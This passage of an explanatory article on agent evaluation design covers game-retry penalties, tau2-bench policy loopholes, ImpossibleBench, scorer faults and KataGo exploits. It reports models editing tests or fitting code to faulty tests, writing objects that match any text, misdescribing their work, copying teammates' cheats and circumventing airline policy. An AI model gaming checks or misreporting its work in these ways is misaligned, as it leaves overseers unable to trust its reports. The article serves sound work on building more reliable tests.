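| o3 | 1009 | About 0.5–1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | Usually well below 1 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | About 0.5–1.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | About 0.5–1.7 |
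| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | Over 5, often over 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | Over 5, often over 10 |

Strong models mostly needed fewer retries, but o3 seems to have needed more than GPT-5.2 and was still rated higher. The uncertainty ranges of their ratings overlap, so a harsher penalty could plausibly have put GPT-5.2 ahead. Under FIDE's rule, which ends the game at the second illegal move, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 would probably have forfeited most of their games, unless many of their retries were for formatting.

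In games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised standard openings and did worse as positions grew more complicated. A common error was proposing a move that left the king in check. Models also needed more retries against stronger opponents. A short test, or one against weak opponents, would therefore make a model look more reliable than it is.

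Chess has no safe default to replace an illegal move because a player can't pass, but poker does. In Game Arena's two-player Texas Hold'em, a model gets one retry after an illegal action. A second illegal action in a row is treated as a check (staying in the hand without betting) if there is no bet to answer, and as a fold (giving up the hand and any chips already in the pot) if there is.

The effect of this default varies from hand to hand. In a sample hand that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues print, GPT-5 mini called a final bet of 10 chips with the worse cards and lost 20 chips in all. Two illegal actions instead of that call would have folded its hand and saved it 10 chips. If it had held the better cards, the same two errors would have lost it the pot. A fold in the results may reflect caution or broken output, and you can tell which only from the log.

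Werewolf is a game of deception in which eight players try to identify the two werewolves among them. If a model's output is still unreadable after a set number of retries, the model forfeits its turn, which the rules always allow. The game continues, but the error may hurt the model's teammates. A tied vote exiles nobody, so one missing vote could save a werewolf.

A default action also has to be harmless in the particular game. In Go, even an obvious default like passing could give the opponent a win, as KataGo's early passes did.

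### Why the poker prompt states the goal

A legal action can still look like an error if the model is pursuing a different goal from the one being scored. Game Arena's poker prompt, which professional players helped develop, instructs the model to maximise its expected winnings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explain that without this instruction, a model could reasonably play cautiously to protect its chips, or play to entertain. The chess prompt specifies the "strongest move" for a similar reason, and the Werewolf prompt puts the team's victory above the player's own survival.

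This makes the poker results easier to interpret. GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model at chess and Werewolf, lost 15.2. It was also the most cautious, folding 43.8% of its hands when the opponent raised. Because the prompt had ruled out caution for its own sake, the tester can count this as weak poker rather than a different understanding of the task. Including the instruction doesn't prove that the model followed it, and earlier experiments with altered rules give some reason to doubt that it did.

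### How a penalty can reverse a ranking

Suppose two models each play 100 games of chess against the same opponent, with no draws. When the harness lets them retry illegal moves, model A wins 60 games and model B wins 50. Model A tries at least one illegal move in 30 of its games, and model B does so in 4. Both models' illegal moves are spread evenly over their wins and losses.

If the first illegal move forfeits the game, model A loses the 18 wins among its 30 affected games, and model B loses two wins. A tester could also deduct part of a win for every affected game.

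| Penalty | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Retry until the move is legal | 60 | 50 |
| Deduct a quarter of a win per affected game | 52.5 | 49 |
| Deduct half a win per affected game | 45 | 48 |
| The first illegal move loses | 42 | 48 |

The models tie when the deduction is a little under 0.4 of a win, so the tester's choice of deduction determines which model wins. If a game lasts 40 moves for each side, illegal moves affect 30 games in 100 even when only about 0.9% of model A's moves are illegal.

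The effect of a penalty depends on which games contain the illegal moves. If all of model A's illegal moves came in games it was going to lose anyway, it would keep its 60 wins even under the harshest rule. Game Arena's data partly fit this pattern, since retries were more common late in the game and against stronger opponents. A tester therefore can't work out a penalty's effect from the average number of retries and has to look at individual games.

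### Report legality separately from strength

For most tests, it is best to allow a few retries, log every rejected action, and report legality and strength separately. The tester can then rescore the same games as if the first rejected action had ended the game. If the games actually stopped there, the tester can't work out how the model would have scored with retries, because there is no record of how play would have continued. The rescored result is still an estimate, since a model might check its moves more carefully if it knew that one error would end the game.

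For legality, the tester should report the share of first attempts that the harness accepted, and count unreadable actions separately from illegal ones. A better parser or a clearer prompt may be enough to fix unreadable actions, whereas an illegal action usually means the agent has misunderstood the rules or the state. The tester should also report how many runs the penalty ended or altered, including those where the harness substituted a default action.

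Leaving out every game with an illegal move can overstate an unreliable model's strength. If model A's 30 affected games were all losses, dropping them would raise its win rate from 60% to 86%.

Outside games, an error should have roughly the same consequences in the test as in real use. A mistyped command in a program-repair task normally produces an error message and changes nothing, so the harness should pass on the message and let the agent continue. Withholding the message makes sense only if the test measures how well the agent keeps track of the state unaided. The rejected command can count towards the agent's limit of 60 actions, which slightly penalizes carelessness and prevents endless retries.

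Some errors should end the run. If an agent tries to delete a customer's database and the harness only blocks the command and requests another, the agent can still score well even though nobody should deploy it. The tester should list such actions in advance and fail any run that attempts one, even if the final state is perfect. The list should exclude minor errors such as a missing semicolon, because failing a run over one would repeat the LG Cup's mistake.

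## Judge a solution that obeys the wording and defeats the purpose

An agent can also follow every written rule and still cause an outcome the rule-maker wanted to prevent. The harness then has nothing to reject, and the problem shows up only in the scoring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's own report on its testing of the model, describes an example from a simulated airline.

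### The upgrade route

The example comes from tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark in which Advani counted false reports of success. The agent plays an airline employee who must follow a written policy when serving a simulated customer. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) quotes the relevant clauses, which state that "basic economy flights cannot be modified" and that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights." Customers with any other ticket can change flights if the origin, destination and type of trip stay the same.

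In one test, a customer with a basic economy ticket asked for an earlier flight, and the answer key called for a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 found that the customer could pay to upgrade to economy and then change the flight, because the ticket would no longer be basic economy. The customer could then move back to the cheaper cabin. The model's recorded reasoning introduced the idea with "this could be a solution!" and concluded, "This would be within policy!"

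The model also found that it could cancel the booking and make a new one for the dates the customer wanted. It reasoned that this didn't count as a modification.

Anthropic thinks empathy for customers in difficulty drove this behaviour. When one customer needed to reschedule after a death in the family, the model's reasoning included "This is heartbreaking". Several versions of the model looked for such routes without being instructed to.

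The scorer counted these runs as failures. Anthropic also wrote a corrected version of the airline tasks, which changed the results considerably:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

The corrections also fixed other faults in the tasks and the grading, so the loopholes account for only part of the rise. Still, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were level on the original tasks and about ten points apart on the corrected ones. Sonnet 4.5's lead over the older Opus 4.1 also disappeared. Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow a policy.

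When Anthropic stated in the policy that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes. The system card doesn't report whether the model also refused changes it should have allowed, so anyone using this fix should check for that.

### Good service, evasion or a faulty task

There is a fairly strong case that this is good service. The policy allows both upgrades and changes to economy tickets. If the airline restricts basic economy so that it can charge more for flexibility, a customer who pays for the upgrade has bought that flexibility, and the airline has lost nothing. An experienced employee might well suggest it.

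The case for calling it evasion rests on the restriction's clear purpose. Anthropic describes the upgrade route as leading to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". The cabin clause partly supports this, because it allows basic economy customers to change cabin "without changing the flights". The optional downgrade looks worse than the upgrade, because if the customer gets the fare difference back, the upgrade served only to avoid the restriction.

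The benchmark's designers did sometimes want the agent to refuse. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), an earlier paper by Cao and two co-authors, describes a task that tests whether the agent resists pressure to cancel or change a basic economy ticket for a customer with a family emergency. In one run, the agent promised to cancel, but the customer ended the conversation before the agent did. The scorer gave that run full marks because the database hadn't changed, though it would also have stayed the same if the agent had done nothing. The benchmark could therefore pass an agent that had agreed to something the policy forbade, even though it could fail another for finding a route the policy seemed to allow.

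Cao defends a third view, that some of these tasks have no single right answer. The policy doesn't specify whether a customer who upgrades from basic economy gains all the rights of an economy customer. Human employees can ask a supervisor or follow office practice, but the agent has only the policy's text.

To test this view, Cao ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each of the 50 airline tasks. Seven tasks depended on an ambiguous clause. Across the three models, the success rate was 37% on those seven and 51% on the rest. GPT-5 had the largest gap, succeeding 32% of the time on the seven and 64.5% on the rest, while the other two models each did about five points worse on the seven. Cao argues that if the seven tasks were simply harder, the strongest model should have had the smallest gap. But seven tasks are too few to put much weight on that pattern.

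The benchmark's later history is better evidence. Sierra, the company behind it, included fixes from users in the next version, tau3-bench. According to Cao, that version allows the upgrade route in one task and requires a refusal in another, although the same clause governs both. The maintainers changed the simulated customers' instructions and the expected answers but not the policy. In a tau3-bench example from *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), the upgrade is even a required first step towards a cheaper nonstop flight.

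If a benchmark's maintainers can't settle on one answer to the question, a tester shouldn't deduct marks from an agent for choosing either answer. Cao's view of the original score is therefore the most convincing. But an airline that wanted to keep customers on their original flights would still have good reason to hesitate before using such an agent, even if it had written its policy badly.

### Rules, customs and purposes in games

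The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) summarises a similar argument among philosophers about games. Formalists hold that the written rules alone define a game and determine which moves it allows. On a strict formalist view, somebody who breaks the rules is no longer playing. The usual starting point for formalism is *The Grasshopper* (1978) by Bernard Suits, who calls playing a game "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". For example, a golfer could most easily get the ball into the hole by carrying it, but the rules forbid this, and golfers accept the restriction because without it there would be no golf.

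Formalism works for KataGo's early pass because exact written rules determined who had won. In the airline case, a formalist would allow the upgrade route if "basic economy" means the ticket the customer holds now, but not if it means the ticket the customer first bought, because the later change would then break a rule. Formalism relies only on the text, which supports either meaning, so it can't settle the case.

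Cancelling and rebooking is more doubtful. The policy allows cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the booking is business class, or insurance covers the reason. A formalist would not let a customer who meets none of these conditions cancel and rebook. But Cao points out that the list may limit only refunds. In different runs of the same task, GPT-5 interpreted the list as limiting all cancellations or only refunds.

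The main objection to formalism is that it gives no guidance when the rule-writers failed to foresee something, and no grounds for calling a rule bad. R. Scott Kretchmar replies on behalf of the formalists that people design games to set a suitably difficult challenge, so a rule that makes a game too easy has failed. That reply is reasonable, but it judges the rule by its purpose rather than by its wording alone.

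In "The Ethos of Games" (1981), Fred D'Agostino argues that players also rely on "unofficial, implicit conventions" to apply the rules. Footballers kick the ball out of play when somebody is injured, though no rule requires it, and amateurs often ignore the offside rule. A conventionalist judging the airline case would say the agent acted properly if the airline's staff normally suggest upgrades to customers who need another flight, and improperly if they would expect a reprimand for it. But the simulated airline has no staff, so there is no practice to consult. The practice of real airlines might be some guide, but the agent couldn't know whether this one followed it.

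*Formalism Conventionalized*, a defence of Suits, tries to combine the two positions. It adds the philosopher David Lewis's idea that conventions are ways for people to coordinate, and uses it to explain how players identify and adapt their rules. This may make formalism work for a football match, where players share such conventions, but it doesn't supply any for the airline.

Critics of conventionalism object that a custom can be bad. If a team had a custom of never passing to black players, the fact that it was customary wouldn't justify it. William J. Morgan answers that people can criticise everyday conventions by appealing to deeper ones, such as the amateur ideal of playing for love of the game. His critics ask what could justify the deeper conventions.

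Interpretivists such as Robert Simon and John Russell say that a game's rules and customs must be read in light of its purposes. They draw on Ronald Dworkin's theory that judges should interpret laws through the principles that make sense of legal practice. Russell's example is an 1887 baseball game between Louisville and Brooklyn. Reddy Mack of Louisville had just scored when he got in the way of Brooklyn's catcher, which allowed a teammate to score too. The rules forbade runners to interfere with fielders, but Mack was no longer a runner once he had scored. The umpire called the teammate out anyway. Russell thinks the umpire was right, because allowing such interference would have turned baseball into wrestling. Baseball later changed the rule to cover players who had already scored.

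An interpretivist would refuse the upgrade route if the airline's purpose was to keep people on the flights they booked, and allow it if the purpose was to sell flexibility. This supports the common objection that interpretivism's principles are often too vague to decide a case. The umpire could be confident that baseball isn't a test of wrestling, but the agent had no comparably clear statement of what the airline wanted.

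An umpire has authority to fill a gap in the rules, but the agent was more like an employee, who can usually refer the gap to somebody else. Tau2-bench lets the agent transfer a customer to a human, so the agent could have explained the upgrade route and asked whether the airline allowed it. That would have been the best response to the original policy, though it might still have been wrong according to the answer key.

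### When the tests contradict the specification

Unlike the airline agent, which followed the wording and failed, a programming agent may pass by departing from the wording. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often this happens by giving agents tasks that no honest solution could pass.

ImpossibleBench adapts two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, which contains short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which contains repairs to real software. A language model altered their tests to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, it changed a single expected answer, so that a function that should return 2 for a certain input had to return 3. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the correct test and added a second one with a different expected answer for the same input.

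An agent that passes must therefore have violated the specification, and Zhong and colleagues call every pass cheating. For the repair tasks, they kept only those where the known correct repair failed the altered tests, which left 349 tasks in each version. They had no standard solutions for the 103 shorter problems, so a few of those may not be impossible.

The agents could read and edit the tests, although the prompt told them not to change them. With a strict prompt, they still passed many of the one-off repair tasks:

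| Model | Impossible repairs passed |
|---|---|
| o3 | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 76% |

GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the short one-off problems. On the conflicting repairs, the Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks. In one case, GPT-5 wrote an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so two tests that demanded different text could both pass.

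Prompt wording strongly affected pass rates on the short conflicting problems. GPT-5 passed 92% of the impossible problems under the loosest prompt, which was to follow the specification and pass all the tests. Its rate fell to 1% under the strictest prompt, which was to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification, and not to fit the code to the tests. o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%.

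"Cheating" is a questionable label under the loosest prompt, because the agent is told to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, and it can't do both. But both models still passed more than 85% under a second prompt that left out the instruction to pass the tests. They seem to have treated passing as the aim anyway.

On the larger repairs, wording helped much less. A looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate on the conflicting version only from 54% to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. Zhong and colleagues got better results by letting the agents report the problem and end the run by requesting human intervention. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less, so the option isn't enough by itself.

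Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but the agents solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write code that recognised a particular test.

### What newer models do

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven newer models 20 small programming tasks of the same kind. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The prompt told the agent to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts:

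| Model | Fitted the code to the faulty test, or edited the test | Explained the conflict clearly in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

The two Claude models reported the conflict between the faulty test and the specification in 238 of their 240 runs. In 97% of the runs where the other models satisfied or edited the test, they recognised the conflict in their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained one choice by writing, "The tests are the source of truth since I can't modify them."

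That is a defensible view of an ambiguous instruction, and some programmers would share it. Hiding the choice is much harder to defend. Kimi K3 satisfied the faulty test as often as Qwen3.7-Plus but usually explained what it had done and asked for a correction, so a user could have fixed the problem. Gemini 3.6 Flash described its code as following the specification in 64 of its 120 runs, which was wrong regardless of whether the test or the specification should have taken priority.

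Ozer and Nti then told the models that the specification takes priority, that they should leave a contradictory test failing, and that reporting the conflict is acceptable. In 280 further runs, no model fitted its code to the faulty test or edited it. The five models that had done so before did so in 88% of the matching runs without the guidance. The researchers added this experiment after the main study, and the tasks were small enough for the conflict to be obvious. The guidance also combined several instructions, so the result doesn't show whether giving the specification priority or permitting the models to report the conflict made the difference.

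Telling agents what will be accepted can make them more likely to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Without that sentence, about 7% of agents working alone cheated, as did 4 of 68 agents in teams. The repair prompts suggested earlier tell the agent that a program's tests decide the result, so they too need a sentence on what to do if a test is wrong.

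Vaid also found that agents copied one another. When the shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The critics' objection to conventionalism applies here, because a faulty scorer had created a bad custom and other agents followed it. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases.

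The good results for Claude models don't hold everywhere. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks and disclosed that it had treated a test specially only when asked for a final report. A tester therefore can't assume that a model that handled one conflict well will do the same in another harness.

### State the purpose and rank the instructions

The person who sets the task should begin by deciding what each restriction is for, and say so in terms specific enough to settle likely cases. "Protect the airline's interests" would leave the upgrade route as doubtful as before. An airline that wants to prevent changes altogether could write:

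> Customers who buy basic economy keep the flights they booked. Do not help them change flights by any means, including by upgrading or by cancelling and rebooking.

If it only wants to charge for flexibility, it could write:

> A customer who upgrades from basic economy and pays the difference may then change flights, but may not return to basic economy afterwards.

Software can sometimes enforce the choice. The policy for tau2-bench's retail tasks also has gaps, but changing an order alters its status, and the system then rejects further changes. Cao found no retail task in which the gaps affected the score. An airline's booking system could likewise record that a ticket began as basic economy.

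The prompt should also rank the sources of instruction. A sensible default is that a stated purpose can rule out something the wording seems to allow, but can't permit something the wording forbids unless a person approves it. Otherwise, an agent could use a general aim such as "look after customers in distress" to justify cancelling a ticket against the rules. For the program-repair task, the ranking might read:

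> If a test conflicts with the written description of the repair, follow the description, leave the test failing, and report the conflict when you submit. You can still get full credit.

The last sentence has to be true, because if the scorer gives every failing test a zero, an agent trained or chosen on that score has a reason to satisfy the faulty test without reporting the fault. But if every flag earned full credit, an agent could avoid hard tasks by flagging them, so the tester should include tasks with no conflict and count needless flags as failures. Asking every agent for a final report also helps, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 disclosed its departures only when Ghosh asked for one.

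Some routes will still surprise the tester, so the results need a category for actions that were unexpected but permitted. In the airline case, the records might look like this:

| What the agent did | Outcome to record |
|---|---|
| Refused the change, as the answer key expected | Expected |
| Used the upgrade route under the original policy | Unexpected but permitted |
| Used the upgrade route after the policy ruled out every route | Broke a rule |
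| Explained the upgrade route and asked a person to decide | Flagged |

Suppose an agent gets the expected result in 35 of 50 tasks, solves six by an unexpected route that the rules permit, and fails the other nine. The tester can report both 70% under the original answer key and 82% with the permitted routes counted, so readers can see how much of the score depends on a disputed clause.

A tester who likes a model may excuse its failures by putting them in this category. To prevent that, two people who haven't been told which model acted or what answer was expected can check each action against the written policy. If they find that the action breaks no clause and defeats no stated purpose, the failure belongs in this category. If they disagree about what a clause means, the clause needs rewriting for every task it governs. Baseball rewrote its rule this way after Mack's interference, but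 tau3-bench changed its tasks one at a time and ended up with opposite answers under the same clause.

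## Test the rules before use, and correct the scores when they prove wrong

Rewriting a clause after a dispute is slow because someone has to recheck every result that depended on it. Testers can catch many faults sooner by trying out the scorer before they test a real agent. Some of these trials take minutes and others take weeks of computing, so it makes sense to start with the quickest.

### Run an agent that does nothing

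The easiest test to run uses an agent that takes no action. Such an agent passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) in τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. In those 19 tasks, the right response is to refuse the customer's request, and the scorer checks only that the database hasn't changed. It therefore passes an agent that never answers as well as one that explains the policy and politely refuses.

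Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported this result in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They also tried an agent that prints the database. It scored 40%, because in one more task the scorer only checks whether the agent's replies contain a certain piece of text. In *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, a talk about the same research, Kang (2025) adds that doing nothing beat o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

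Refusal tasks are worth keeping, since a real airline needs agents that can say no. But these tasks make the overall score hard to interpret. An agent that passes 25 of 50 tasks might have refused correctly 19 times and completed only six of the 31 tasks that required a change. The tester can report the two groups separately and count a refusal only if the agent tells the customer or transfers them to a person. The researchers' code repository, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, now includes a patch that stops the do-nothing agent from reaching 38%.

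The opposite is also worth trying, an agent that grants every request. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide, describes a similar problem with web searches. Developers who test only whether a model searches when it should may end up with one that searches for almost everything. Anthropic's team therefore added questions that the model should answer from memory.

### Work through a checklist

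The Agentic Benchmark Checklist includes reporting the results of trivial agents. Zhu and colleagues compiled the list from their own experience of building benchmarks, good practice elsewhere, and faults others had already found.

Most of the checklist concerns two properties. A test has *outcome validity* if a pass indicates that the agent did the task. It has *task validity* if an agent can do the task when, and only when, it has the ability the test is meant to measure. The do-nothing agent exposed a lack of outcome validity, because the scorer recorded successes for an agent that hadn't helped anyone. A task that depends on a deleted web page lacks task validity, because even a capable agent can't do it. The rest of the checklist covers reporting, such as whether the developers describe known faults and estimate their effect.

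When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks, they found problems with task validity in seven, problems with outcome validity in seven, and gaps in the reporting of all ten. These are some of the faults they measured:

| Benchmark | Fault | Property affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | The tests varied the numbers in the input but never its shape or memory layout | Outcome validity | Correctness overstated by about 31% |
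| WebArena (websites) | The scorer accepted some empty replies and ignored irrelevant additions | Outcome validity | Scores overstated by 1.4–5.2% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents could overwrite the tests | Task validity | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
| OSWorld (computer use) | Websites had changed, which broke 13 of 46 browser tasks | Task validity | One agent's browser score understated by 28 points |

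OSWorld's fault appeared after its developers had finished it, so a benchmark that uses outside websites needs periodic rechecking even if nobody edits it.

A checklist can miss a benchmark's errors if people fill it in wrongly. On the project's website, UIUC Kang Lab gives τ-bench 100 out of 100 for task validity. Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench credit for correct answers because its developers described checking them by hand. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, later found errors or ambiguities in half of τ-bench's airline tasks, including wrong dates of birth and answer keys that broke the airline's own policy.

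They were more sceptical of BIRD, a benchmark in which a model turns questions into database queries, and marked it down because nobody had fully verified the answers on which both annotators agreed. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) justified that doubt by finding many errors in a BIRD test set, even though two people had annotated each item independently and an expert had reviewed the work.

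### Feed the scorer answers with known results

Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task, meaning an answer that is known to work and should pass. If the scorer rejects it, the scorer or the task is broken. The tester can then change the solution in small ways and check that the scorer responds correctly. For the program-repair task used as an example throughout, the set might include these states:

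| Final state | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The original code, unrepaired | Fail |
| A known correct repair | Pass |
| A correct repair that works in a different way | Pass |
| Code that gives the right answers only for the tested inputs | Fail |
| A correct repair that breaks another feature | Fail |
| A correct repair plus a stray file of notes | Whatever the prompt says about leftover files |

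Testing a scorer on near misses matters as much as testing it on good answers. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites, includes an attack in which the agent makes a database pause if a guess about its contents is right, then measures the delay. The scorer looked for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing the command anywhere, even where the database would never run it. This overstated performance by 32.5%. Testing the scorer with one harmless query that contained the command would have revealed the fault.

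Values exactly at a limit are also worth testing. In several tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, the instructions were to reach a certain score, but the scorer required agents to exceed it. According to Anthropic, models that followed the instruction failed and those that ignored it did better. Testing the scorer with a reference solution that exactly reached the stated score would have revealed the mismatch.

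Scorers also reject correct answers that come in an unexpected form. CORE-Bench asks agents to rerun the code of published scientific papers and answer questions about the results. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Opus 4.5's score on it rose from 42% to 95% after a researcher at the company found faults in the scoring and the team used a less restrictive harness. One fault was that the scorer rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…".

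Someone who reads this quickly could conclude that bad scoring had hidden more than half of the model's ability. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the benchmark's developers, separates the two changes:

| Harness | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The developers' own | Original | 42% |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | Original | 78% |
| Claude Code | Corrected by hand | 95% |

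About two-thirds of the rise therefore came from the new harness, and 17 points came from the scoring. The harness's effect also varied between models, and the older Claude Opus 4.1 did almost ten points worse with Claude Code.

The scoring fault is easy to understand from the way the developers had set the acceptable range. They ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of the next run 95% of the time. For three runs with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual formula is

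$$\bar x \pm 4.30\, s\,\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}} .$$

If the runs give 96.10, 96.12 and 96.14, $s$ is 0.02 and the scorer accepts anything from about 96.02 to 96.22. If all three runs give 96.124991, $s$ is zero and the scorer accepts only that number. The scorer was therefore strictest when the code gave the same result every time. Submitting each reference answer rounded to two decimal places would have exposed the problem.

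The corrected score of 95.5% on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard doesn't quite match the published description of the corrections. The leaderboard's percentages fit a set of 45 tasks, so the earlier 78% is 35 passes. The developers marked eight more answers as correct and removed one task because its data had disappeared from the web. That should give 43 passes out of 44, but 95.5% is 42. Either the removed task had counted as a pass or one of the eight answers had already passed. The difference is only about two percentage points, and a list of every changed task would show which explanation is right.

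Many of these faults had gone unnoticed because earlier agents weren't good enough to reveal them. When the developers built CORE-Bench, the best agent scored about 20%, but Opus 4.5 later often solved tasks by correct methods they hadn't expected. Testers should therefore accept new forms of correct answer as agents improve, and look first at tasks that every agent fails. If no strong model passes a task in a hundred attempts, Anthropic considers the task more likely to be broken than too hard.

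### Search for exploits, and search again after every repair

A set of known answers covers only the faults the tester has thought of. To find others, the tester needs an opponent or agent that is rewarded only by the score. The adversary that beat KataGo by provoking an early pass was one such opponent. A single search isn't enough, as what happened after the repair shows.

Wang and colleagues repaired KataGo by letting it pass only when it had no legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. They also stopped it from playing inside that territory, so that it wouldn't fill in its own liberties before it was allowed to pass. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The repaired program seemed nearly as strong as the original, beating it in 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits per move. Both results are slightly further below half than chance would usually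 explain, but a tester who saw only these results would probably have approved the repair.

Wang and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the repaired program. One of them, which began as an early version of KataGo, repeatedly set up seki standoffs like the one described near the beginning. The repaired KataGo wasn't allowed to pass there, so it played into the standoff and turned an 8.5-point win into a 25.5-point loss. Search couldn't help because the ban removed the pass after the search had finished, so the program had to play another move even if it had found that passing was best.

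Another adversary found the attack on ring-shaped groups. To check whether the repair had caused these weaknesses, the researchers tried both adversaries on the unrepaired KataGo. The seki adversary lost, so the ban had created that weakness. The ring adversary won 97.3% of its games at 4,096 visits, so that weakness existed before the repair. Testers can make the same comparison whenever a new failure follows a repair.

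A different restriction on passing later kept KataGo from taking easy wins. Researchers trained an adversary that opened by passing several times. If KataGo had White, it could have passed too, ended the game and won through komi, but its `conservativePass` option prevented this. The game continued, and the adversary usually won by capturing a ring-shaped group. It won 91.5% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Turning the option off defeats this adversary, although the researchers think that training against KataGo with the option off would have produced another. They aren't sure how much the opening passes helped, so the losses are best seen as the result of KataGo's older weakness with ring-shaped groups, which the option made harder to avoid.

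Tseng and colleagues had already put the KataGo network in those games through nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained the network against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved network. With at least 16 visits per move, each new network usually beat the adversary it had trained against, and the final one beat all the earlier adversaries. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing as the network, won 81% of its games against the final network at 512 visits. The last adversary in the series, which had trained for longer, still won 42% at 65,536 visits. A system repaired to resist every known exploit may therefore have learned to resist little beyond those exploits.

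Scorers are usually ordinary programs, and their faults are easier to correct than a neural network's, so KataGo's record may overstate how hard they are to fix. But the ban on passing was also ordinary code, and it still caused harm in a position nobody had considered.

A simple way to look for loopholes in an agent test is to put a strong agent in a closed copy of the harness, tell it to get the highest score by any available route, and read what it did. This would probably have exposed a flaw in SWE-Lancer quickly. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the agent's file system, but an agent could list and overwrite the files without the password. It could have earned full marks by replacing each test with one that always passes. Agents can also find shortcuts without looking for them. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading the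 history that earlier attempts had left in the code repository.

After each repair, the tester should rerun the do-nothing agent, the known answers and all the old exploits, and then start a new search for exploits. The search has to stop somewhere, so the report should say how extensive it was, as in "We found no exploit in 200 attempts by this model", so that readers can judge the result.

### When somebody disputes a result

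Some faults will turn up only after the scores are public. The tester can resolve them much more easily with a full record of each run. Kirgis and colleagues define log analysis as the systematic study of what an agent received, did and produced. They want the log to include the scorer's input, instructions and decision, because the scorer may have caused the fault. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends deciding on the purpose of the analysis, such as checking whether a test worked as intended, before reading anything.

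Kirgis and colleagues tried this on runs of the τ-bench airline tasks by 13 models. They began with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks where the more capable models did relatively worse. Two language models read the logs and judged whether each result was right, and then people checked every task. The researchers concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine of these, the expected answer conflicted with the policy, in eight the instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or scorer contained an error.

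Their measure was the chance that an agent passes a task on all five of five attempts:

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}5 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\binom{c_i}{5}\bigg/\binom{n_i}{5}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, and the agent passed task $i$ in $c_i$ of $n_i$ attempts. Averaged over the 13 models, the metric rose from 20.8% on all the tasks to 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. Before the patch, an agent that did nothing would have beaten the 20.8% average, because it passes the same 38% of tasks on every attempt.

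Logs can also show differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores overall, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

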